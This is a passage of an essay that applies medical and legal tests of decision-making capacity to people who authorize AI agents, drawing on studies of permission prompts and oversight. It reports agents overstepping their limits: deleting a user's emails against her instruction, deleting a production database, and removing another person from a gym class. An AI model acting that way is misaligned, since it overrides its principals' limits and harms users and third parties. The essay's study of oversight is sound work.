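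Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", a step in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space, and that her instruction was lost as a result. But when she confronted the agent, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. An agent's message about its own past conduct is weak evidence, but no outsider seems to have checked Yue's explanation. Krebs on Security (2026) and the other outlets were retelling her posts and screenshots.

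This looks like an error, not a failure of appreciation. Yue evidently believed that her agent might delete things, because she told it to wait for her approval and had tried the same routine on a "toy inbox" for weeks. But she wrongly predicted that what had worked on a small inbox would work on a huge one. When someone asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails, she called it a "rookie mistake" and said that she had become overconfident. Since she admitted this so readily, she doesn't seem to have been holding rigidly to a belief.

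One can argue the other side. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language doesn't necessarily set an enforced limit. A safety researcher presumably knew this about agents in general, but she may have thought the one she was using was an exception. Finding out would have required asking her beforehand why she trusted it, and nobody did. What she wrote afterwards suggests that an error is the more likely explanation.

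Practice seems to have affected Yue and the students in opposite ways. After a 45-minute session, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw as riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and on average they leaned towards saying they would hesitate to connect their real accounts. Weeks of practice made Yue more confident. The likely reason is that the students saw the agent do something they couldn't undo, while Yue saw only successes with the toy inbox. This is a guess from one small study and one anecdote. But if it is right, a trial run meant to help a principal appreciate the risk should include a failure, such as the agent deleting a folder of dummy files.

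### Executives and the records of their own firms

The students and Yue typed their own instructions and saw the results themselves, so their experience is not evidence about executives, who often do neither. An executive's beliefs about her firm's agents come largely from her staff and suppliers. If her head of technology wrongly tells her that the purchasing agent can't sign a contract worth more than $10,000, and she believes him, she needs better information but isn't in denial. Her appreciation is in doubt only if she gets the right information and still won't apply it to her own firm.

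Under the rule about documented symptoms, an assessor can check appreciation against a firm's permission settings and incident logs, much as the MacArthur study used the hospital chart. A chief executive might have read about the Replit agent that deleted a production database, while her own logs show that her firm's agents have the same kind of access and have twice changed live records by mistake. If she accepts the logs and says that the savings are worth the risk, she appreciates the risk, however reckless her colleagues think her. But if she reads the logs, has no reason to doubt them and still says that such a deletion couldn't happen at her firm, she resembles the man who refused lithium.

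Executives' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe. A patient usually has little to gain by pretending to be well, although some do so to leave hospital. A chief executive has investors, customers and lawyers who may all prefer her to sound confident. Her plans are better evidence, as they were for the woman with gangrene. An executive who calls her agents perfectly safe but has paid for insurance and daily backups probably appreciates the risk quite well.

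To measure appreciation, a survey of business leaders would have to ask each leader how likely an agent is to cause a serious loss at her own firm and how likely it is to do so at another firm with the same controls. If leaders typically gave their own firms much lower odds, that would suggest that many of them were making an unjustified exception for themselves. A survey might also find that the leaders who give agents the most authority know the least about them. That would be alarming, but it would show a gap in understanding rather than appreciation, since someone who has never heard of a risk can't be refusing to believe that it applies to her.

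Even then, the survey couldn't show which of them had failed. Some would have good reasons for the lower figure, such as unusually careful staff, so an average is at most a reason for an assessor to look more closely.

### When other people bear the consequences

The clinical test of appreciation suits patients better than officials because it is mainly about consequences for the person who decides. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes how the MacCAT-T interview scores appreciation, with up to two points for acknowledging that the information applies to oneself and up to two for recognizing the treatment's possible benefits.

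Suppose an official authorizes an agent to decide 200,000 benefit claims a year, and it wrongly refuses 1% of them, which affects 2,000 households. The official may know the error rate and correctly believe that it will hardly affect her, because she draws a salary and will never file a claim. If appreciation covers only consequences for oneself, she meets the standard without considering those households.

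The same problem arises when an executive's agent cancels suppliers' contracts, and it can arise even with private users. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that an agent removed another participant while trying to move its user up the waiting list. The user could have appreciated everything the booking meant for him without considering the person who lost a place.

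Medicine and law sometimes consider whether a person understands how a decision affects others. *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder* cites research on offenders with mental disorders, mostly psychotic ones, in which many counted as incompetent because they did not appreciate that their disorder might make them more dangerous to others. *JB* similarly made the other person's consent part of what JB had to understand. In both examples, the danger came from the person's own illness or behavior. The official's connection to the harm is less direct, because the harm comes from a system she put in place, and she may never learn who it turns down.

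The definition can stretch to cover this if an official's "own situation" includes her job. She would then have to recognize that the error rate applies to the people in her charge, and that they will lose money because of what she authorized. An official fails if she accepts the 1% error rate in general but insists without reason that it doesn't apply to her department's claimants, and won't reconsider when shown claims that her own office wrongly refused.

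An official who accepts all this but blames the supplier for the refusals is a less clear case. She has the facts right, and reasonable people might share her view of who is to blame. Assessors should be slow to treat that view as a failure of appreciation, even if a court or legislature would hold her responsible.

The test also should not require her to imagine what losing the money would be like for each family. It would be good if officials did this more often, but those who sign ordinary benefit rules rarely do, and nobody doubts their capacity. *JB*'s limit on what a person must foresee should protect officials who use AI, but it also means that officials can pass the test while thinking little about the people affected, as is common in bureaucracies.

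When a government gives an AI system a role in its decisions, the contract and the published rules can show how much authority it handed over, but not what the responsible official believed. To learn that, an assessor would need something like a staff memo listing wrongly refused claims and the official's reply. Even a flat denial might not reveal what she believes, because admitting the errors in writing may expose her department to appeals. And because a department has no beliefs to test, if a dozen people signed off on the system, the assessor has to work out which of them actually made the decision.

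There is also less reason to give the benefit of the doubt to an official than to a patient. She holds her power over other people's benefits on the public's behalf, and if she loses it she still runs her own life. A government can therefore demand far more of her than the capacity test does, for example that she review a sample of refused claims every month. It can also forbid her to delegate the decision, however well she appreciates the consequences.

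## Reasoning and expressing a choice when an agent asks for approval

Someone can understand an agent, and accept that its risks apply to her, without comparing it with the alternatives. To test whether a patient has made that comparison, clinicians ask how she reached her decision. Appelbaum suggests asking what makes the option she chose better than the others. The MacCAT-T interview scores reasoning on four items, each worth up to two points: whether the patient can name the treatment's consequences, compare the treatment with the alternatives, say how it would affect her everyday life, and make a choice that follows from her own explanation.

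Expressing a choice is much easier to test than reasoning. Appelbaum would ask the patient what she has decided or, if she hasn't decided, what is making it hard. Frequent reversals may indicate incapacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. In English law, even blinking for "yes" is enough to communicate a decision.

People can express a choice clearly but reason poorly about it. Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, interviewed 76 Japanese outpatients who were about to start an anti-dementia drug. The patients averaged 1.8 points out of 2 for expressing a choice, but only 0.9 for naming consequences and 0.7 for comparing the options. Even the eight with moderate dementia averaged 1.9 on choice. A clear answer is therefore poor evidence that someone has compared the options, and so is a click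 on "Allow" when an agent asks for approval.

### Comparing delegation with the alternatives

Suppose a landlord is thinking of letting an agent answer her tenants' emails. She could instead answer them herself, or give the agent a narrower task, such as drafting replies for her to send. To show reasoning, she would have to name some consequences of each option. If the agent answers the emails, for example, tenants might get replies at night, but the agent might promise a repair she can't afford. She would also have to say how each option would change her week, and choose the one her reasons support.

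If she says that nobody else should ever agree to lower a rent, and then lets the agent settle rent disputes, her choice doesn't follow from her reasons. An assessor should point this out before drawing any conclusion, because she may not have considered that settling a dispute can mean lowering the rent.

Under Berg and colleagues' low standard, a person's reasons don't have to be good. "I hate email" is enough if she can connect it to the option she picked. A chief executive who hands purchasing to an agent because a rival did also meets the standard, provided she can say how this compares with keeping her buyers or letting the agent handle only small orders.

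If a prompt offers only "allow" and "deny", the user can't authorize something narrower than what the agent proposed. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and asks for approval before irreversible steps. Four of them wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval.

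The comparison should also include the work of checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people either checked an AI's work less carefully or spent longer checking it than the task would have taken them. If the landlord plans to read every reply before it goes out, she may save little time.

### Reasons borrowed from the AI

The landlord may have asked the agent whether to delegate, and her reasons may be a summary of its answer. Patients often get their reasons from doctors. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, one patient described joining a clinical trial without questioning it, trusting that the doctors wouldn't offer anything stupid. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a systematic review, found that some patients had agreed to treatment without understanding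 it.

Some patients entrust the decision entirely to their physician as a matter of principle, an approach that *Japanese cancer patient participation in and satisfaction with treatment-related decision-making* describes as *omakase*. One patient learned only that there would be no problems if surgery took place soon, and discussed no other options. Patients who took this approach were quite satisfied with how the decision was made.

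*Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* sets out an objection, based on John Stuart Mill's idea of autonomy, to letting patients hand their decisions to clinicians. Doing so gives patients more freedom of choice but less personal autonomy, just as a monk who freely chose to obey his superiors isn't autonomous. The objection has force, but it concerns how much patients should be allowed to give up, whereas a capacity test assesses what they are able to do. A patient who trusts her surgeon may still be able to weigh the options herself.

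Reasons the principal got from the agent should therefore count if she can reason with them herself. Suppose the agent told the landlord that tenants value quick replies. An assessor could ask what she would do if most of her tenants preferred to wait for a reply from her. If she says she would keep the agent only for routine questions, she is reasoning with what it told her. If she can only repeat that the agent recommended the arrangement, she hasn't yet shown any reasoning, but the assessor should question her further before concluding that she can't reason about the decision.

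Deference can also be a reason in itself. "I follow my accountant's advice on tax" is sensible if the accountant has been right for years. Following an agent's advice about whether to authorize that same agent is harder to justify. A surgeon who recommends surgery also has an interest in the answer, but the patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon. An executive may end up asking the supplier's sales staff, but neither they nor the agent itself can provide a second opinion.

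### Finding errors in an agent's record

People also take their reasons from the agent when they check its finished work. Magentic-UI displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on whether people could use such a record to find errors.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

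The second study compared three summaries of the record. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. Several participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that he or she could have followed a similar one. These participants had judged the plan and assumed that the agent had carried it out properly.

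For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary display, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary one.

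The samples were tiny, and the agent ran on models that are now out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current products. The participants' difficulty is more likely to last, since they had experience with agents and could use the web to check.

"The steps look sensible, so the answer is probably right" is a weak inference, but it would meet the low standard for reasoning. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, may explain some of the mistakes. The results weaken the case for treating approval of a finished task as proof that the person weighed it independently.

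### Yan's simulated day

Yan tested whether people control an agent better by setting rules in advance or by deciding as it works. In August 2026, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying afterwards. It proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly about the trip.

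One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

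| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions and reported feeling in control.

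The rules blocked few actions because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. A bigger limitation is that participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes of supervising a simulation, with none of their own money or messages at risk.

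### Preference without commitment

The participants who chose "ask" expressed a clear choice by the clinical standard, and the software carried it out by asking them. But they had chosen when to decide, not what to decide, and Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. A patient who tells her surgeon "ask me again before you do anything else" has made a similar choice, and how well it protects her depends on the answers she gives later.

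Most of these rules were consistent with what participants had said earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about two examples in each category. When people in the rules group answered "ask" to both, they nearly always chose "ask" as their rule (51 of 52 cases). They usually chose it when their two answers differed, too (53 of 66). This makes sense because the categories were broad. "Never spend money", for example, would have blocked both the lounge pass and the $35 ride to the airport that the task required.

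The 22 cases in which someone answered "never" twice or "allow" twice are more puzzling, because only 11 of them became the matching rule. Two examples are weak evidence of a firm view, but the people in the other 11 cases apparently had a preference and did not commit to it.

Participants also sometimes reversed themselves. In the rules group, the agent asked 56 times for approval of an overreach action matching an example to which the participant had earlier answered "never", and participants approved 24 of these requests. The wording may explain some of these reversals. The earlier question described private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", whereas in the later prompt the agent only asked to read them, without mentioning that this went beyond the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A prompt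 that did so might have reminded people of their earlier answer.

Wording can't explain why the rules group approved more than the others, however, since all three groups saw the same descriptions. People with a "never" rule received no prompts in that category, so those who did were probably more permissive to begin with. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but this is a guess, since Yan's study did not collect their reasons.

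These results are not good evidence that participants lacked decision-making capacity. In the rules group, 33 of the 35 people approved at least one overreach action, so a capacity test that counted such an approval as a failure would fail nearly all of these ordinary adults. Yan assigned most participants to their groups at random, so the difference between the groups is better evidence about the permission designs than about the participants' abilities.

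Some of the approvals may also not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport said yes, and the call seems harmless. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and agrees may have decided to extend the task. Approvals to read private messages are more worrying, but an assessor would need to ask the person why she agreed.

Some users of coding agents make the commitment that Yan's participants avoided, but they commit to allowing the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. These users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.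 They have compared their options and made a choice that governs every later action.

In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might name the file to be run, setup.py, without showing what its code would do. If the code deletes data, a user who clicked "allow" has clearly chosen to run the file but can hardly be said to have chosen the deletion.

### Withdrawing an authorization

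*Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship* describes an 85-year-old woman who left decisions to her doctors but said she would try a drug and stop taking it if she didn't tolerate it. She relied on her doctors' reasons for starting the drug, but she could still decide for herself to stop. A principal who accepts an agent's advice about delegation has the same protection only if she can stop the agent in time.

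The ability to withdraw matters more for an open-ended authorization than for surgery. A patient can't undo an amputation, but she agreed to that operation on that leg, whereas the landlord never agreed to any particular email. The best evidence that the agent's hundredth reply still reflects the landlord's will is that she could have stopped it and didn't. If she had no way to stop it, her silence isn't evidence. An authorization she can't revoke in time is therefore a weaker expression of her will, even if she had full capacity when she gave it.

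To revoke in time, she has to notice the problem, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers even when checking was their only job. She also needs a control that works wherever she is, which Yue lacked when her agent was deleting her emails. And she has to act before the damage is done. If the landlord reads the day's replies in the evening and finds that the agent has promised four new boilers, disconnecting it will prevent further promises but won't undo those four. An executive who revokes a purchasing agent's access still has to honor the contracts it has signed.

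For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. This would cut the number of prompts, but it treats silence as approval, and a landlord who is asleep hasn't expressed a choice. She should at least know in advance that an unanswered prompt means yes, since the consequences of not deciding are relevant information under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The countdown seems acceptable for filing an email, but the agent should wait for an answer before lowering a rent.

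The Act requires only brief retention, which works well for a single operation. But a rule the landlord sets in March may still govern her agent in November, and she can't withdraw a rule she has forgotten. Authorizations could expire after three months unless she renews them, although a renewal notice is one more prompt she might approve without reading.

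## Telling incapacity apart from inadequate explanation

When someone gives a wrong answer about her AI agent, she may be unable to understand the right one, or nobody may have told her. The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Starson v. Swayze* (2003) largely on this difference.

### The physicist who refused medication

Scott Starson had no formal training in physics but had published several papers on it. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had admitted him many times since 1985, most often with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The Ontario Review Board had ordered him detained for 12 months after he was found not criminally responsible for making death threats. His doctors wanted to give him antipsychotics, mood stabilizers and other drugs. He refused because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking and stopped his work, and he said that becoming normal "would be worse than death for me".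 He accepted that he had mental problems but not that they were an illness.

A doctor found Starson incapable of deciding whether to take the drugs. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, the tribunal that reviews such findings, agreed, but two lower courts did not. The Supreme Court upheld the lower courts by six votes to three, so he could refuse the drugs.

Justice Major, writing for the majority, explained the test in paragraphs 79 to 81. A patient doesn't have to call his condition an illness, but he must be able to recognize that it may be affecting him. The statute also requires the *ability* to appreciate the consequences of a decision, not actual appreciation. An assessor should start by checking actual appreciation, because a patient who shows it has the ability. A patient who doesn't show it may still have the ability, for example if his doctor never told him the consequences. The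 Board therefore has to find out why he fails to appreciate them. It can find him incapable only if his mental disorder prevents him from appreciating them.

According to the majority, the Board hadn't done this. The Board faulted Starson for not seeing how refusing treatment might affect his future hearings before the Ontario Review Board, but neither psychiatrist who testified had discussed this with him. It also found that he didn't appreciate that his condition might get worse, although nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood that.

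Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that the test concerns ability and that neither missing information nor disagreement with a doctor proves incapacity. But she pointed out that an assessor can't observe an ability directly and has to infer it mainly from what the person says and does. She thought the doctors had tried hard enough to explain. When one went through the risks and benefits of the drugs, Starson cut him off and rejected all "chemicals". The other said he couldn't engage Starson in any discussion of his illness or the drugs. Starson also insisted that without treatment he would go back to a life even better than before. Because he denied that his condition did him any harm, McLachlin thought asking him whether it might get worse would have been "pointless".

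The majority seems right about the hearings, since nobody had raised that consequence with him. McLachlin's argument is stronger on the drugs, which his doctors had tried to discuss. The majority answered that Starson knew the drugs would slow his brain down and refused them for that reason. So the judges disagreed about the evidence from Starson's hearing, not about what the test requires. McLachlin's worry still matters for any procedure based on the majority's reasoning. If an assessor always has to explain one more time, nobody will be found incapable, and people who need protection won't get it.

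### The duty to explain first

In *Starson*, poor explanation is one possible reason for a patient's failure. English law goes further and makes a good explanation a condition of finding anyone incapable. Section 1(3) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a general duty to take all practicable steps to help. Section 3(2) applies the same idea to understanding, so a person who can understand an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language or with visual aids, does not count as unable to understand. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* confirm that an assessor may not find a person incapable unless someone has first presented the information in this way. They also mention other help, such as a comfortable setting or an expert who can help her express her views.

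Medical research has a similar rule. Under international guidelines quoted in *Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia*, researchers should allow adequate time for consent and use "evidence-based methods for imparting information to ensure comprehension". The burden is on the people seeking consent, because they know the subject and can change how they explain it.

Most people who set up an AI agent get much less help than this. They may see a page of permissions and a link to the terms of service. If a user then can't say what the agent can do with her bank account, an assessor following the English rule couldn't yet find her incapable, because nobody has explained it to her properly.

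### What to do when a principal fails a question

Together, *Starson* and the English Act suggest four questions that an assessor should ask, in this order, when a principal gets something wrong:

1. Did anyone tell her this fact?
2. Did they put it in terms she could follow?
3. Does she grasp it after a better explanation?
4. If she doesn't, what prevents her?

Suppose a retired teacher wants an agent to read her email and pay her bills. The assessor asks what she could do if the agent paid the wrong person. "I'd press undo," she says. She is wrong, because the undo button brings back deleted emails but can't reverse a payment.

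The assessor first looks at what the teacher saw when she set up the agent. If the setup screens show an undo button and never mention payments, her belief that she can undo a payment is a sensible conclusion from incomplete information. The assessor then tells her that the button doesn't work on payments. If she replies that she had better limit them, she has the ability, and the vendor needs to fix its setup screens.

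The vendor may have disclosed the fact on page 14 of the terms, in the sentence "Transactions initiated through connected accounts may be irrevocable upon settlement." If so, the answer to the second question is no. A suitable version would be "If it pays the wrong person, you may never get the money back, and the undo button won't help." For most failures by ordinary users, the inquiry probably ends at the first or second question, though nobody seems to have counted them.

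Repeating the sentence she has just heard is not enough to answer the third question. The assessor could describe a new case, in which the agent pays $400 to a fake plumber on a Friday and the teacher notices on Sunday, and ask what happens if she presses undo. If she says that nothing happens and the money may be gone, she has understood, and her earlier mistake no longer counts against her. If she then decides to let the agent pay her bills without any limit, that might be unwise, but the assessor has no reason to find her incapable.

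If she still says she would press undo, the assessor has to find out why. The cause may be temporary, such as exhaustion or a hearing aid she left at home. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* (Evans, Yorganci and colleagues, 2020) recommends designing consent procedures around levels of capacity that vary and change. Here, that would mean coming back another morning. She may suspect that the assessor works for her bank and wants to put her off the agent, in which case her daughter or a friend could try explaining instead. Or she may have a reason for her answer. If her bank refunded a mistaken payment last year, she may think that pressing undo will alert the bank and get her another refund. She could be wrong about the bank's policy, but she can check by phoning the bank.

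Now suppose none of this applies. She has early dementia, and two people have explained the point to her on three different days. Each time she agrees that undo won't work on payments, but a few minutes later, while still deciding, she says again that she would press the undo button. The assessor now has good evidence that an impairment prevents her from keeping the fact in mind long enough to use it. She probably lacks the capacity to authorize this agent to pay her bills, but she may well have the capacity to let it sort her email, where undo works as she expects.

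Under English law, an assessor who reaches the fourth question and finds no impairment can't call the teacher incapable, however many times she answers wrongly, because an impairment must cause the incapacity. The majority in *Starson* required much the same link, so a diagnosis alone is not enough. If the teacher had dementia but answered wrongly only because of the setup screens, the dementia would be irrelevant.

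The procedure works a little differently for executives and officials. A patient can wait for her doctor to tell her things, but an executive often has a duty to ask. If a company's head of purchasing never asked whether the new agent could sign contracts, the answer to the first question is still no, since nobody told her. She may have been negligent, and the company may want to discipline her. But negligence is a failure to use an ability she has, whereas a finding of incapacity would excuse her, because it would imply that she couldn't have done better.

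### How much a better explanation helps

Campbell, Susser and colleagues (2017), in *Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process*, measured how many people failed after one explanation and passed after another. They were recruiting Xhosa people in South Africa for a study of the genetics of schizophrenia. Half of the 1,056 participants had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, and the other half were controls in treatment for other medical conditions. According to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*, the ethics committee required capacity screening only for the people with schizophrenia, but the researchers screened everyone the same way.

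A nurse explained the study in Xhosa, using descriptive phrases where the language had no word for a genetic term. She then asked ten questions on topics such as the study's purpose and risks, and scored the answers out of 20. A score below 14.5 counted as insufficient understanding. The nurse then explained again whatever the person had got wrong, often in different words, and repeated those questions.

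| Scored below 14.5 | People with schizophrenia (528) | Controls (528) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first explanation | 290 (55%) | 172 (33%) |
| After a second explanation | 38 (7%) | 13 (2.5%) |
| After up to two more rounds | 0 | 0 |

Of the 462 people who failed at first, 411 (89%) passed after one further explanation. The whole process took 15 to 30 minutes. Treating the first score as final would have excluded more than half of the people with schizophrenia, and a third of the controls, from a decision they turned out to be able to make.

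Scores also depended heavily on which nurse gave the explanation. After Campbell and colleagues adjusted for other factors, participants who saw the best-scoring nurse averaged 3.4 points more on the first attempt than those who saw the worst-scoring one. Not having schizophrenia was associated with only 1.5 more points, and secondary education with 1.4. Some of the gap between nurses may come from differences in marking, since each nurse marked the answers to her own explanations. But the gap suggests that a low first score can be due more to the person explaining than to the person listening.

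These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. Campbell and colleagues had no comparison group that went without the extra explanation. The nurses also asked the same questions again right after correcting the answers, so some participants may have repeated what they had just heard. For this reason, the retired teacher needs a new example rather than the same question again.

Other ways of improving an explanation have had mixed results. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, a review of 54 interventions from randomized trials, found that multimedia presentations raised understanding by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.20 to 0.85, so the true effect could be zero. Improved consent forms raised understanding by 1.47 standard deviations in the eight trials that compared them with standard consent. However,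 in the two trials where both groups had a proctor with them, the gain was only 0.33 and could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from having a person in the room, although two trials are too few to establish that.

Visual aids, which the English Act mentions, can also fail to help. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 patients to a capacity interview with or without three aids: a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the drug's actual packaging. The 14 who saw the aids averaged 4.85 out of 6 on understanding, and the 16 who didn't averaged 5.27. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a benefit. The patients who had tried out the aids beforehand had all called them helpful, so an AI company shouldn't assume that its explanation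 works because users say they like it. Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the scan and the diagram were too difficult. They also cite earlier research on patients with mild Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, in which a slideshow and an improved consent form worked equally well, while going over the material again aloud was associated with better understanding.

The evidence that explanation improves appreciation is weaker. *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* describes a small study, without a control group, that trained patients to recognize their own thinking biases. Their understanding and reasoning improved, but their appreciation did not. If the teacher knows that payments are final but is sure that her own agent would never pay the wrong person, the assessor should ask why she is so sure instead of explaining the undo button again.

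The trials favor asking the user a question, finding out exactly what she got wrong, correcting that, and testing her again. This method is cheap and easy to copy, and a vendor could build it into the setup of any AI agent that handles money. Campbell and colleagues also offer an answer to McLachlin's worry about endless explanation. They allowed four attempts and would have excluded anyone who still scored too low. An assessor of principals could set a similar limit, as long as the attempts differ and the assessor then looks for the cause of the last failure instead of treating it as proof of incapacity.

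### When the vendor can't explain either

The procedure assumes that somebody knows the answer, and in medicine somebody usually does, at least roughly. But suppose the teacher asks what the agent will do after a year of running on her accounts, when it will be acting on thousands of notes it has made about her habits. The vendor has never run it for longer than two months, and its engineers can't predict the result from the way they built it, so there is no known answer for the vendor to disclose or for her to understand.

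Starson's doctors had a milder version of this problem. One testified that it was "unclear" whether treatment would get him to a normal level of functioning, and the other said that only 60% of patients respond favorably to new treatment with such drugs. They also disagreed about whether his condition was getting worse. The majority held that the Board couldn't blame Starson for failing to see benefits that the evidence didn't establish. McLachlin replied that he only had to be able to appreciate the *possible* benefits, and that a patient can weigh the chance of a cure without doctors guaranteeing one.

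Both arguments apply to the teacher. An assessor can't fail her for not knowing what the agent will do in a year, because the vendor's chief engineer doesn't know either. But the assessor can reasonably expect her to understand that nobody knows, and that the agent might therefore do something neither she nor the company expects. A vendor can explain this in one plain sentence. If she understands it and sees that it applies to her own bank account, she passes.

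The teacher may still be able to use and weigh the information that "nobody knows", even though it gives her no odds, as a 60% chance would give a patient. People often make decisions without odds, as when they marry or move to another country, and nobody doubts their capacity for that reason. She can still ask how much money the agent could lose in the worst case, and whether she could live with it. But her consent covers less than it seems to, because agreeing to take a risk of unknown size is not the same as agreeing to whatever the agent turns out to do.

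The defect therefore isn't in the teacher. If the vendor knew that it couldn't predict the agent's behavior and let her think otherwise, the defect is in the disclosure. Once the vendor admits this, further disclosure won't help, and the remaining defect is in the system or its testing. If the vendor could learn how the agent will behave by running it on dummy accounts for a year, "nobody knows" means only that nobody has tested it, and the assessor should send the question back to the vendor. If no feasible test would settle the question, the vendor can still cap what the agent may spend, wipe its notes every month, or not sell it for paying bills.

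English law points the same way, since nobody can give the explanation that it requires before a finding of incapacity. Behavior that nobody can foresee may not even count as relevant information. (Facts that experts know but no human mind could follow are a different problem.)

Suppose an assessor called the teacher incapable anyway. The decision would pass to someone else, perhaps her daughter, who can't predict the agent any better. The company would have nothing to fix, because the problem would officially be that the wrong person had used its product. If the agent then sent $9,000 to a stranger in its eleventh month, people would ask why the daughter had allowed it, when they should be asking why the company sold an agent for unsupervised payments after testing it for only two months. Companies would also have less reason to study their agents, because the less they found out, the more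 customers would count as incapable and the less blame the companies would receive.

Holding the vendor responsible for what it failed to disclose or test could get the teacher her money back without declaring her unable to decide. A finding of incapacity would arguably sometimes help her too, since courts may release an incapable person from a contract, but she would lose authority over her own affairs, and the finding would do nothing for the next customer.

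Finding that a user *has* capacity can also shift responsibility. A vendor could display "Nobody knows what this agent will do" on the first screen, make every user pass a quiz on it, and then treat every loss as a risk the user knowingly accepted. But a patient's valid consent to an operation doesn't excuse a surgeon who performs it carelessly, and a user's consent shouldn't excuse a company that skipped tests it could easily have run. Consent is an even weaker excuse when an official uses an agent to decide benefit claims, because the claimants never accepted the risk.

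## Whether normal cognitive biases can amount to incapacity

Imagine two finance directors who have each let an AI agent pay their firm's suppliers. Both have read logs showing that the agent pays about one invoice in 200 twice. Both insist this doesn't matter because they would spot any duplicate, but the same logs include a dozen they missed, and neither can say why next time would be different. One director is in a manic episode, while the other is healthy but thinks very highly of her own judgment.

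Each director knows a relevant fact and fails to use it. In England, an assessor could find the manic director incapable of authorizing the agent, but not the healthy one. It matters whether that difference is justified, because most principals are presumably healthy, and many of their mistakes will be ordinary ones, such as trusting a machine too much or overrating themselves.

### The diagnostic threshold

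The diagnostic threshold is the English rule, in section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, that incapacity must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Act's official notes give psychiatric illness, learning disability, dementia, brain damage and toxic confusional states as examples. The impairment may be temporary. Coventry City Council's guide to the Act also mentions drugs and alcohol, so even the healthy director might lack capacity if she set up her agent while drunk, though she would regain it once sober.

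It seems hopeless for a lawyer to argue that overconfidence is a disturbance too, on the grounds that the notes only give examples. A disturbance is a departure from the way a mind normally works, and most minds are sometimes overconfident. The council's guide points out that everyone has trouble making decisions now and then, and that the Act is about more than that.

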